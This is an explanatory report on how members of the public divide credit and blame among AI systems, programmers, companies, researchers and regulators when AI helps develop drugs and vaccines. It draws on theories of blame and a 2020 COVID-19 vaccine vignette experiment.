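# How laypeople share out credit and blame when an AI system helps to make a medicine

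## AI-made medicines and how researchers measure credit and blame

Companies and universities now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, software that learns patterns from data, to choose or design some of the substances that become drugs and vaccines. Programmers build and train the AI system, researchers run the experiments, a company usually owns the product, and government bodies pay for some of the work and decide whether the medicine can be sold. When the medicine protects people or makes some of them ill, the public can credit or blame any of these parties or the AI system itself.

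Social scientists study how people assign credit and blame mainly by giving them short invented stories and asking questions about them. Only one study comes close to covering both credit and blame for a medicine made with AI, a 2020 experiment about a COVID-19 vaccine with 572 people in the US and UK. The rest of the evidence comes from related subjects, such as AI in the clinic. Interpreting this evidence requires knowing what an AI system does in developing a medicine and exactly what the researchers asked.

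### From compound to patient

A drug project usually begins with a target, often a protein that a virus or a disease depends on, and researchers search for a compound that blocks it. Vaccine researchers look instead for an antigen, the ingredient that provokes a protective immune response. Laboratory scientists make, or synthesize, the promising candidates, test them on cells and animals, and adjust them.

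The drug is then tested in people, in trials that a company, university or hospital sponsors and doctors carry out. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) summarises the three phases from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase 2 looks for an effect and for side effects in up to several hundred patients, and about 33% move on. Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25% to 30% get through. At those rates, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. The company then applies to a regulator, which approves or rejects the drug. If it is approved, doctors and nurses prescribe it or give the injection.

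An AI system can enter at several of these points, and a Chinese COVID-19 pill called Mprosevir shows how complicated its role can be. The pill blocks an enzyme that the coronavirus uses to cut out the proteins it needs to copy itself. *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026), a report from the Chinese outlet Tide News (潮新闻), describes how a team at Westlake University searched for it in a DNA-encoded library, a pool of compounds in which every molecule carries its own DNA barcode. Researchers put the target protein into the pool, pull it out again and read the barcodes of the molecules that stuck to it. But many molecules stick in the wrong place or stick to almost anything.

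Westlake's library held 49 billion compounds, and the screen produced a little over 100 promising ones. According to 刘 (2026), in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, the team had already used AI models to help set the screening conditions. Chemists would normally make and test all 100 or so, one by one. The team instead trained a model on the target and used it to pick nine molecules for synthesis, six of which strongly blocked the enzyme. The researchers chose one of them as their candidate six months after first cloning the target protein. They spent the next two years trying to improve on it, feeding laboratory results back into the model and using its predictions to plan the next round, but the original molecule was still the best.

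The AI's share of that success is hard to measure. By a crude count of compounds, the chemical screen reduced the number of candidates by a factor of several hundred million, and the model's selection reduced it by a factor of about eleven. But the second reduction saved months of expensive laboratory work, and AI was also used in the first. The human roles overlap as well. 潮新闻 describes Professor Huang Jing as the specialist in models and algorithms, Professor Hu Qi as the head of the work on the target protein and the drug experiments, and Wang Tingliang, an assistant to the university's president, as the person who took the project from raising capital to market. A survey that lists "programmers", "researchers" and "company" separately would therefore divide the members of a single team.

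In other projects, developers use AI earlier or later. AIAIAI.FYI lists rentosertib, a pill for lung scarring, whose makers say generative AI supplied both the target and the molecule. It also lists an asthma antibody whose maker used AI to make it bind more tightly and last longer. Huang told 刘 that developers still mostly use AI for one isolated step of early research, and that AI has cut costs but not yet transformed how the industry finds drugs.

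### Where regulators stand

AIAIAI.FYI reported that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). China's regulator has conditionally approved Mprosevir for adults with mild to moderate COVID-19, according to *Primer fármaco innovador de China desarrollado con ayuda de la IA recibe* (2026), but the news came from Westlake University, which developed the drug.

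Conditional approval lets a company sell a drug before finishing the required confirmatory studies. This approval can expire. In April 2026, China's drug regulator gave companies with expired certificates three months to apply for more time or a different study plan (国家药监局, 2026).

The label "AI-discovered" is disputed. Nimbus, the firm that found zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and AIAIAI.FYI quotes Nimbus's research president as saying that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The pharmaphorum article on the pill does not mention AI. Someone who learned of zasocitinib from that article would not know of an AI system to credit or blame for whether the pill cleared their skin.

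The public also has little track record by which to judge AI-made medicines. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes that few AI drugs have reached trials. Those that have tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1, but that advantage may not last through the later phases. One closely watched candidate for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial.

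### A vaccine designed by computer

AI-designed vaccines have also reached human trials. In June 2026 the University of Cambridge reported the first human trial of pEVAC-PS, a vaccine against the Sarbeco coronaviruses, the group that includes the virus that causes COVID-19. A team under Jonathan Heeney collected all the genetic sequences of these viruses that surveillance programmes had logged, and used machine learning to design one antigen with the features common to the whole group. It was the first vaccine tested in humans whose active component came entirely from computer simulations. The 39 healthy volunteers had no significant side effects.

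Researchers do not yet know whether the vaccine protects anyone. Lutton (2026), in *Researchers test single vaccine built to prevent future coronavirus pandemics*, describes four groups of volunteers who each received two doses, from 0.2 mg in the lowest group to 1.2 mg in the highest. Immune responses were modest. Antibodies rose in the higher-dose groups, but the researchers could not easily tell how much the new vaccine had contributed, because the trial ran through several waves of COVID-19 and all the volunteers had had earlier vaccines. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine*, also lists the trial as open-label, meaning that everyone knew what they were getting, and non-randomised, meaning that doses were not assigned by chance.

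The two universities that ran the trial announced it in nearly identical words, except that the University of Cambridge wrote that the trial proves the "safety" of this way of designing vaccines, while the University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new ‘universal vaccine’ technology* (2026) uses the word "effectiveness". A phase 1 trial of 39 people can support only a modest claim about safety. Members of the public who read Southampton's version would think they were assigning credit for a proven success.

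They might also have found a reason to blame someone. Lutton reports seven severe reactions, all in one participant in the first group, which the researchers attributed to a COVID-19 infection within a week of the vaccination. If the researchers are right, nobody is at fault. But a person who heard only that a volunteer fell ill after receiving an AI-designed vaccine could well blame the AI system, Heeney's team, the Cambridge spin-out company DIOSynVax, the Southampton hospital trust that sponsored the trial, or the public agency Innovate UK, its main funder.

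### Credit, blame, punishment and awareness

In everyday speech, the word "responsible" covers several judgments that researchers distinguish. Credit is the praise people give a party for a good outcome, such as a vaccine that works. Blame is the judgment that a party is at fault for a bad outcome, such as side effects. Punishment is the penalty people think a party should bear, and it needs a separate question. Awareness is how much people think a party knew about what the product would do.

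One person can consistently give different answers to these four questions about the same party. For example, a respondent might read that an AI-designed vaccine has caused a rare heart problem. She may blame the AI system heavily because the vaccine it designed did the damage, but assign it no punishment because a fine or a prison term means nothing to software. She may think the company is only slightly at fault but still want it to pay a large penalty, because it earned money from the vaccine and the penalty will make it more careful next time. She may consider the researchers who studied the trial data the most aware party, but hardly blame them if they published the risk.

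How awareness affects blame depends on the circumstances. A party that knew about a danger and hid it is more to blame, while not knowing may count as an excuse, or as carelessness if the party ought to have checked. Credit and blame are also separate judgments. Our respondent could praise the programmers warmly for a vaccine that works but, if it had caused harm, excuse them because no one could have predicted it. If the only question on a questionnaire is "who is responsible?", each reader has to decide which of these things it means, and two people who give the same number may have answered different questions.

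### Stories and random assignment

Real cases are poor test material because there are few of them and they differ in many ways at once, including the disease, the company, the severity of the harm and the press coverage. Researchers therefore write vignettes, which are short invented stories or news items that respondents read before they answer questions. They can change one detail of a vignette and keep the rest the same. For example, the vaccine might work in one version and cause side effects in the other, or an AI system might design it in one version and a human team in the other.

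In a between-subjects design, researchers randomly assign each participant to read one version of a story. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, trust in vaccines and everything else, so a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the detail that changed. Showing each person only one version also keeps them from seeing the comparison. Someone who judged an AI system and then read the same story about a human scientist might guess the point of the study and make the two answers more alike to look fair.

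The design has two drawbacks. People vary widely in how harshly they judge anything, so detecting a given difference takes more respondents than it would if each person answered both versions. The design also yields only averages. If the group that read about success gives the company an average of 70 points of credit, and the group that read about side effects gives it an average of 50 points of blame, the 20-point gap is between two different groups of people, and no individual in the study necessarily holds both views.

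People who read a vignette also learn from it which parties were involved and what each one did. Outside a study, they have to work this out themselves, often from a headline. Vignette studies are therefore good evidence of how people reason from given facts, but weaker evidence of whom they would think of first.

### Three answer formats

Once researchers have fixed the story, they still have to choose how people can answer. They can ask respondents to rate each party separately, say from 0 (no blame) to 100 (the most blame possible), to divide 100 percentage points among the parties, or to choose the party most responsible. The same opinion can look very different in these three formats. Suppose, as an invented example, that a respondent rates how much five parties are to blame for a vaccine's side effects, and the researchers then add health workers to the list.

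| Party | Blame rating (invented) | Share among five parties | Share among six parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | 30 | 15% | 12% |
| Programmers | 40 | 20% | 16% |
| Company | 70 | 35% | 28% |
| Human researchers | 50 | 25% | 20% |
| Government | 10 | 5% | 4% |
| Health workers (added) | 50 | – | 20% |
| Total | 200, then 250 | 100% | 100% |

A party's share is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings. The company's rating of 70 out of a total of 200 gives it a 35% share. Adding health workers with a rating of 50 raises the total to 250 and lowers the company's share to 28%. Every other existing share also falls by a fifth, even though the original ratings have not changed. In general, if the original ratings add up to S and the new party's rating is r, each original share is multiplied by S/(S + r), which here is 200/250, or 0.8.

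A party's share of credit or blame is hard to interpret without knowing how many parties were being judged. Participants may judge an AI system the same way in two studies yet give it 15% when there are five parties and 12% when there are six. Comparing each share with an even split, which is 20% for five parties and about 17% for six, roughly corrects for this. In this example, the AI system gets less than an even share in both studies.

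Shares also don't show how much blame a respondent assigns in total. A milder respondent who halved all five ratings, to 15, 20, 35, 25 and 5, would produce the same percentages as the harsh one. A respondent who blames nobody can rate everyone zero, but cannot divide 100 points unless the list includes an option such as "no one" or "bad luck". This is a serious defect when the real cause may be a coincidental infection.

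The table assumes that the five ratings stay the same when the sixth party is added. People may revise them, since adding a party suggests another possible explanation. People who assign percentages directly also need not reduce every share proportionally. For example, they might take all 20 points for the health workers from the company's share.

Asking respondents to choose one party is quick and the results are easy to report, which suits opinion polls, but this method discards the most information. The respondent in the table picks the company, so the AI system's 30 points are not recorded. The results can also mislead when the list divides the humans into several parties but counts the AI system as one. If 30 of 100 respondents choose the AI system, 25 the company, 25 the researchers and 20 the programmers (invented numbers again), a newspaper can truthfully report that people blame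 the AI most, although 70 of the 100 blamed a human party.

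## What theories of blame and praise predict

Psychologists have proposed theories of how people come to blame someone, and philosophers have argued about who deserves blame when a learning machine does harm. Few of them had medicines in mind, so the implications for a vaccine designed with AI have to be inferred. The experiment in *Public Willingness to Get Vaccinated Against COVID-19* (Lima, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) provides two cases to which the theories can be applied. One news item described a highly effective vaccine, and another described a vaccine that gave some people headaches and fever for a few hours. The candidates for credit or blame were the AI system, its main programmer, the company that developed it, the human researchers, the government and the health worker who gives the injection.

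### The path model of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish blaming someone from judging that something bad has happened. Blame is directed at a person or group, and people who express it must be able to give reasons for it. The paper's "path model" describes the series of questions people work through in deciding whether to blame someone, where each answer determines the next question.

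Malle and colleagues' model of blame begins with an event that violates a norm. A few hours of fever after a vaccination barely violates one, since many adults expect such side effects. People then look for an agent who caused the event. If they find none, they may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame. The norm must also apply to the agent, and the agent must be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people excuse infants. An AI system that picked the vaccine's compound is clearly among the causes of the fever, but it may not be an eligible agent. The model allows for such uncertain cases, and Malle and colleagues give the example of a 12-year-old murderer.

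People next ask whether the agent acted intentionally, which in the everyday concept requires desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. If so, they consider the agent's reasons. A company that released a vaccine knowing it would cause fever gets little blame if it did so to save lives, because that is a justification, but a lot if it did so only to beat a competitor.

If people judge that the agent did not cause the event intentionally, they do not consider its reasons. They ask instead whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, meaning that it could both foresee the event and stop it. They blame a party for something unintended only if it had both the obligation and the capacity. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the model, without the step about reasons, to accidental harm by generative AI.

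Vaccine developers don't intend to cause headaches, so most readers of the second news item should follow the unintentional path. Malle and colleagues expect people to settle obligation before capacity, because a party's role is usually enough to establish an obligation, while capacity depends on what the party knew and what tools it had. Newspaper readers know that a drug company has to test what it sells and that a regulator has to keep unsafe products off the market, but they know almost nothing about who in the laboratory could have spotted the problem. They should therefore mainly blame companies and regulators, which also have the capacity to prevent harm, since a company can run another trial and a regulator can refuse approval. A programmer has less obligation and less capacity, and a nurse who gives an approved vaccine has little capacity beyond checking the patient's records.

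One complication is that the company Lima and colleagues list is the AI system's developer, whose duty to patients is less obvious than a vaccine manufacturer's. Another is that the model supports firmer predictions about which parties get more blame than about how much each gets. If no one could have removed the fever without giving up the vaccine, every party had little capacity to prevent it, and nobody should get much blame. The parties would have had more capacity to prevent harm from a serious heart problem that showed up in the trial data, so blame should be higher in that case.

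There is also less evidence for the obligation step than for the others. Malle and colleagues cite research in which people in higher positions had stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and got more blame for them. But they acknowledge that direct evidence is sparse, because most studies use stories in which the agent clearly has a duty.

In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a response to Malle and colleagues, Spellman questions the order of the steps in their theory. Spellman argues that people may go back and forth between whom they blame and what they think caused the harm, and that blame depends on imagining how things could have gone differently. The original theory has room for the second point. Malle and colleagues describe a study in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to seat belts. In a vaccine story, learning that a program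 chose the compound by itself could have a similar effect. Readers can easily think "if only a human had checked", which leads them to blame the people who should have done the checking.

The theory covers blame, so any prediction about credit extends it. A vaccine's makers intend it to protect people, so laypeople would presumably consider the makers' reasons and praise those who were trying to save lives. The researchers should then receive considerable praise, and the company less if people think it was after money.

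Questionnaires may also distort blame, and the theory helps to explain how. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later restatement of the model, describes how the harm blaming can do leads communities to demand evidence for it. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, points out that an AI system suffers no such harm, which makes it a convenient target. People who answer an anonymous survey about software also risk nothing by being unfair.

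### How much mind the AI seems to have

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, suggest that moral judgment rests on a template of two perceived minds: an agent who intends something and a victim who suffers. People perceive minds along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency, the ability to plan and act, makes an entity a candidate for blame, while experience, the ability to feel, makes it a candidate for being wronged. On this account, people blame an AI system to the degree that it seems to have a mind, mainly one that plans.

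In *Holding Robots Responsible*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues (2019) expect blame for a robot to depend on how much people think it is aware of its situation, acts intentionally and has free will, as well as on how human it seems and how much harm it can do. A program that searches for compounds has no face or voice and would score low on most of these. But people who read in the news that an AI "discovered" a vaccine by itself should see more of a mind in it, and so blame it more if the vaccine causes a fever, than people who read that chemists used software to rank candidates.

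Joo adds that experience, the capacity to feel, matters for blame alongside agency, because an entity that cannot feel may not grasp what its actions do to others. Joo also suggests that an AI that seems to have a mind can serve as a scapegoat, taking some of the blame off the humans around it. Joo tested these ideas on moral violations by AI, such as putting high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines, rather than on harm caused by a medicine itself.

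The account predicts less about a vaccine that works, since there is no suffering victim to complete the template. If perceived agency matters for credit as it does for blame, an AI system that people see as capable of planning should get more credit when a vaccine works and more blame when one fails. The account doesn't predict whether the credit or the blame would be larger, unless the outcome itself changes how much mind people see in the system.

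This theory and the path model overlap, because an entity that cannot understand norms is not an eligible agent in the path model either. Their predictions differ when people see an AI system as a brilliant planner but do not think it has any duty towards patients. Gray and colleagues' account then predicts that the AI will get more blame the more mind people perceive in it. The path model predicts no blame if the harm is unintended, because blame then requires an obligation to prevent the harm, and cleverness only increases the AI's capacity to prevent it.

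People may not need to perceive a mind in order to assign blame. *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, a published reply, acknowledges the theory's appealing simplicity but points to situations in which blame seems to require neither agency nor harm, as usually defined. If that is right, people could blame the AI for the fever even if they think it is only a program.

### The responsibility gap

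Both psychological theories are about whom people do blame. Whom they *should* blame is a separate question, and the best-known argument about AI and responsibility is an answer to that one. In 2004 a programmer turned philosopher, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternative actions.
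2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for its normal use and the manufacturer for any defect. If you burn down your house with a candle, it is your fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the maker's.
3. Programmers do not write the behaviour of a learning machine line by line. It comes from training and from the machine's surroundings. Nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, and a machine that keeps learning while in use will make mistakes as part of the process.
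4. For some of its actions, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict the machine well enough to control it.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing number of machine actions, a situation called the responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no senior pathologist. Its programmers made it err on the side of false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed cancers. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible when the program misdiagnoses a healthy person with cancer, provided that everyone knew its limitations beforehand. He rejects having a human expert confirm each diagnosis, because the program is meant for places that have no expert.

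Matthias's argument fits vaccines badly because people check an antigen proposed by an AI system before any patient receives it. It must pass laboratory tests, three phases of trials and a regulator's decision, and the cancer program lacks human checks of this kind. A company can learn from a trial that one recipient in five gets a fever, even if the programmers have no idea why the model chose one molecule over another. It can then list the fever in the patient leaflet, which serves the same purpose as the machine's manual. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers.

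Trials can miss very rare harms. A side effect that affects one person in 100,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing among 3,000 vaccinated volunteers. No one may have had control over that harm in the sense of the first premise. But the harm is missed because the trial is too small, and the same problem exists for a vaccine designed entirely by people. AI would widen the gap only if its designs failed in ways that the usual tests are less likely to detect.

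The argument also applies to credit, though discussions of the responsibility gap mostly concern harm. Matthias counts praise and gratitude among the ways of holding someone responsible. Programmers who could not have predicted which compound their system would select have a weaker claim to praise for that choice, even if they deserve plenty for building the system.

None of this predicts how the public will assign blame. If a survey finds that most people blame the programmers, that would not refute the argument, because those people may be acting unjustly, and a survey in which people blame the AI would not show that the AI deserves it. The argument yields a prediction only if ordinary people accept the first premise and believe that the programmers lacked control. They should then give the programmers less blame and less credit as the AI system works more independently. The path model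 makes much the same assumption in its capacity step.

Matthias has more recently emphasized corporate power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Agency spread over people and machines

One view is that the gap arises from looking for a single responsible individual. Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, starts from the premise that whoever or whatever carries out an act is responsible for it. If an act is possible only when people and things take part together, then the combination carries it out and is responsible for it. Hanson opens with Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients waiting for donor organs. People, databases and software produce the ranking together, so on this view they are responsible for it together.

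Hanson thinks responsibility requires awareness of consequences and freedom of choice, which only the humans have, so he does not hold the computer responsible by itself. But responsibility also requires that the act was done, and the humans and the computer did it together. He applies the same reasoning to good deeds. If two people use a rope to rescue a toddler from a well and could not have managed without it, he credits the rescuers and the rope together.

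Many readers will doubt that the rope bears any moral responsibility. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, objected that an object can be necessary for an outcome without being morally responsible for it. The objection was to an earlier version of the theory, in Hanson's (2008) *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, which treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. The 2009 paper answers partly by pointing to cases in which nobody can separate the contributions. That doesn't help with the rope, whose role is easy to describe, but it is more persuasive for a project like Mprosevir, where laboratory results went back into the model and its predictions shaped the next experiments.

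Gunkel (2017), in *Mind the gap*, compares this hybrid view with two alternatives. One is to treat every machine as a tool and hold only humans responsible. This keeps responsibility clear but could make developers overcautious, although Gunkel allows that caution might be good, as in testing pharmaceuticals. The other is to give machines some moral responsibility, much as the law treats corporations as persons. The hybrid view matches how complex projects work, but somebody still has to decide which part of the network is responsible for what. Until they do, each part can pass the blame to another, and sometimes nobody ends up responsible. Gunkel's example is the collapse in the 2008 financial crisis, which involved a very complex network. After a vaccine injury, the company might blame the model, the programmers might blame the data that the researchers gave them, and the researchers might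 blame the regulator who approved the trial results.

Applied to the public, the hybrid view implies that people will spread both credit and blame over humans and AI. Lima and colleagues therefore see their results as support for it. The support is limited, because respondents who rate the AI system separately are treating it as a separate bearer of responsibility, which Hanson declines to do, and because a survey cannot establish where responsibility really lies.

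### Side effects and intentions

The path model puts intended and unintended harm on different branches, so its predictions depend heavily on what people count as intentional. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, found that people's judgments of intent are not neutral. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman, with half randomly assigned to each of two versions. In one, a vice-president proposes a new program that will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. In the other version, the program helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little.

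Of those who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% of those who read about help said that he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who ignores the danger to his soldiers, 77% said the harm was intentional and 30% said the help was. Across the two experiments, people assigned an average of 4.8 points of blame for the harm and 1.4 points of praise for the help, on scales from 0 to 6.

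Knobe later answered two critics who accepted the finding about how people use the word "intentionally" but questioned what it shows. That dispute matters less here because the blame and praise ratings, which differ by more than three points, do not depend on the word.

The chairman got little praise because the good he did was incidental to him. Protection is the aim of a vaccine, and researchers who spend years trying to stop a disease care whether they succeed. His case therefore does not show that people will blame a vaccine's makers for side effects more than they credit them for its success.

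| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Aim** | The vaccine protects people | The vaccine fails to protect people |
| **Side effect** | It happens to protect against another disease too | It causes headaches and fever |

Knobe compared good and bad side effects (the bottom row). The vaccine experiment compares an intended good outcome (top left) with a bad side effect (bottom right), so it changes both whether the outcome is good and whether it was intended. If credit turns out higher than blame, this may be because people reward success they think someone worked for, and the chairman effect could still be present. A fair test of that effect would need a vaccine with a welcome side effect.

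The chairman also knew that the harm would happen and said he did not care. A story about mild side effects usually includes neither detail. If people learned that executives had expected the fever and had not cared, they might call it intentional. The prediction for the company would then change sharply, because on the path model's branch for intentional harm, a profit motive increases blame.

### The predictions side by side

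For the normative arguments, the table gives what follows if the public reasons in the same way.

| Theory | The vaccine works | It causes mild side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path model | Credit for those who aimed to protect people (an extension of the theory) | Little blame overall; most of it for companies and regulators |
| Mind perception | More credit for the AI the more it seems to plan | More blame for the AI the more it seems to plan, perhaps with less for humans |
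| Responsibility gap | Less credit for programmers when the AI works independently | Less blame for programmers when the AI works independently |
| Distributed agency | Credit spread over people and AI | Blame spread over people and AI |
| Side-effect experiment | No prediction, since protection is the aim | Much more blame if a party foresaw the harm and did not care |

The theories are easiest to tell apart by how people judge the AI system. If people blame it more when it finds the compound on its own, that favours mind perception. If they rate it as barely aware of what the vaccine would do, yet blame it about as much as its programmer, that result would be hard for both psychological theories to explain.

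## How a 2020 experiment divided credit and blame for a COVID-19 vaccine

The COVID-19 vaccine experiment tests several of these predictions. Four researchers in South Korea ran it: the computer scientists Gabriel Lima and Meeyoung Cha, the nursing professor Chiyoung Cha and the nurse Hyeyoung Hwang. They posted a preprint in June 2020 and published a journal version a year later. *COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance in the US and UK* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about how willing people were to accept a COVID-19 vaccine and whether news about it would change their minds. Credit and blame were the last of the preprint's five research questions, and the stories suit the earlier questions better.

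### The participants and the stories

The team recruited 630 adults in mid-April 2020 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They used quotas to match the US and UK samples to each country's population by sex, age and ethnicity, but not by education. About 60% of the participants had a university degree.

The team then removed 58 people, leaving 572 (287 in the US and 285 in the UK). Some had read an article in less than half the expected time or spent more than six minutes on it, and others had failed a check on what they had read. People who had read about an AI program also had to remember that an AI took part. This rule is sensible because people can't judge an AI they didn't notice, but it means that all the ratings of the AI come from attentive readers, while many people who skim a real headline about a new vaccine would miss the AI.

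Participants first answered questions about how worried they were about COVID-19 and how readily they sought medical care. They then read two invented news articles. The first announced the start of a vaccine trial, and each person saw one of three versions:

- In the human version (202 people), researchers developed the vaccine entirely by themselves, in collaboration with various institutes.
- In the collaboration version (180 people), an AI program called SAM identified a set of promising compounds. Human researchers picked the best one and synthesized the vaccine.
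- In the AI version (190 people), SAM found the most effective compound and the researchers only synthesized the vaccine.

After saying how willing they would be to vaccinate themselves, their children and their elders, the participants read the second article. It was set in mid-2021, when a COVID-19 vaccine finally had approval and was available to the public. This article also came in three versions:

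- The success version (206 people) described the vaccine as highly effective and compared it with the average for existing vaccines.
- The side-effects version (168 people) mentioned reports of headaches and fever.
- The neutral version (198 people) covered neither effectiveness nor side effects.

Everyone then rated the researchers, the government and the health worker who gives the injection. The 370 people whose first article mentioned SAM also rated SAM, its main programmer and the company that developed it. The parties appeared one at a time in random order, each with a slider from 0 to 1. People who had read the success or neutral version rated how much credit each party deserved, while those who had read about side effects rated blame and punishment. Both groups also rated awareness.

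The two articles had three versions each, which makes nine combinations. The table gives estimates of how many people read each combination, assuming that each person's two versions were assigned independently.

| First article | Success | Neutral | Side effects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 73 | 70 | 59 | 202 |
| Collaboration | 65 | 62 | 53 | 180 |
| AI | 68 | 66 | 56 | 190 |
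| Total | 206 | 198 | 168 | 572 |

Only about 109 people rated how much blame the AI system deserved (168 × 370/572, or the sum of 53 and 56 in the side-effects column), while about 261 rated its credit. Before recruiting, the team calculated that it needed 204 people in each country to detect a small-to-moderate effect reliably. That calculation was for the whole design, and the findings on blame for the AI come from about half that many people across both countries. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3 (assumed, but plausible for a slider from 0 to 1), an average from 109 people would have a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. That is precise enough to tell heavy blame from light blame, but not to rank parties with similar ratings.

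### What the real SAM had done

SAM, short for Search Algorithm for Ligands, is a real program from Flinders University in Australia. Lima and colleagues write that it "has independently developed a highly effective flu vaccine". They cite a 2019 Business Insider article, which ScienceAlert republished as *The World's First AI-Developed Vaccine Could Prevent Another Horror Flu Season*. The university's own announcement, *U.S. clinical trials for more effective flu vaccine* (2019), says the technology is believed to be the first human drug completely designed by AI.

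SAM's part was much narrower than that. It found one ingredient of an adjuvant, a substance added to a vaccine to strengthen the immune response. Nikolai Petrovsky, who led the work at Flinders and is research director of the vaccine company Vaxine, described the steps to Business Insider. The team first trained SAM to distinguish compounds known to activate the human immune system from others that do not. A second program then generated trillions of chemical compounds for SAM to sift. The researchers synthesized its top candidates and tested them on human blood cells, then in animals.

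According to The Lead South Australia's *AI used to develop better flu vaccine*, SAM's ingredient was a very short single strand of DNA that took about six months to find. It works with a sugar-based ingredient that had taken people 30 years to develop, and Petrovsky called the combined adjuvant a "bolt on" to existing flu vaccines. So SAM did not design the sugar-based ingredient or the part of the vaccine that teaches the body to recognise flu.

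Nobody had shown by April 2020 that the result was highly effective in people, either. Petrovsky's evidence in 2019 came from animals, and a US trial was only getting under way. Its results came out five years after the experiment, in *A phase I study of the safety, reactogenicity and immunogenicity* (Hegmann, Walter and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 241 healthy adults received one of two standard flu vaccines, either plain or with one of two adjuvants. Immune responses were similarly strong in all six groups, and the Flinders adjuvant brought no notable benefit. Most adults have been exposed to flu many times, through infection or vaccination, which leaves an adjuvant less room to help.

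The participants were therefore judging an invented achievement. The fictional SAM found the key compound in a COVID-19 vaccine, while the real SAM had improved an additive to a flu vaccine, perhaps only slightly. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, because a vignette only has to be believable. But the ratings show how people judge an AI that newspapers present as a vaccine's discoverer. People might give less credit and less blame to an AI whose role sounded as small as the real SAM's.

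Petrovsky gave SAM credit for the discovery, telling The Lead South Australia, "We can't claim we discovered the second component, the AI discovered it." He added that his team had trained the system and then made and tested what it found. The experiment's second article was also closer to the truth than the experimenters could have known. *Post-Hoc Analysis of Potential Correlates of Protection* (Petrovsky, 2024) describes SpikoGen, a COVID-19 vaccine that contains the same adjuvant and had its phase 2 trial in mid-2021. No version of the experiment has used this real case.

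### Much more credit than blame

The study's clearest result was that people gave every party far more credit for the vaccine's development or effectiveness than blame for its side effects. The table summarises the preprint's results for each party; the figures in the last three rows are estimates.

| Party | People rating credit | People rating blame and punishment | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
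| Human researchers | 404 | 168 | More credit than the government, similar blame |
| Government | 404 | 168 | Smallest drop from credit to blame; among the most punished |
| Health worker | 404 | 168 | Less punishment than the government |
| AI system | 261 | 109 | Rated much like its programmer; less punishment than the government |
| Main programmer | 261 | 109 | Rated much like the AI; less punishment than the government |
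| The AI's company | 261 | 109 | Punishment about level with the government's |

The difference between credit and blame has an F statistic of 802.4. F compares the variation between groups with that among people within a group, and in a study of this size, any value above about 4 is statistically significant.

The figure probably makes the result look more certain than it is. In the experiment, 202 people rated three parties each and 370 rated six, which produced 2,826 ratings of credit or blame. A person who is generous to one party is likely to be generous to the others, but the preprint describes an ordinary analysis of variance, which would treat those ratings as independent. For the journal version, Lima and colleagues corrected for this by using models that give each participant a personal baseline. At least one finding changed. In the preprint, people were significantly less willing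 to take an AI-developed vaccine, but in the journal article the difference was not significant.

The credit–blame gap does not depend on this choice. In the worst case, each person would have given every party the same rating, and the 2,826 ratings would contain only as much information as 572. Dividing F by five to allow for this still leaves about 160, so the gap is real. F does not measure the gap's size in slider points, however. In the preprint's text, Lima and colleagues describe it only as "vastly less blame", though they plot the averages for each party in a chart.

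The most obvious reason for the low blame is that hardly anything went wrong. The headaches and fever passed within hours, and the article added that nobody had suffered complications and that the vaccine was the most effective way to fight the pandemic. Lima and colleagues included this reassurance partly to avoid turning readers against vaccines, a reasonable precaution in April 2020. But it may also have improved readers' opinion of the vaccine, leaving them little reason to blame anyone. In the preprint, people who read this supposedly negative article became more willing to take the vaccine than people who read the neutral one, by 0.113 on a scale from −1 to 1.

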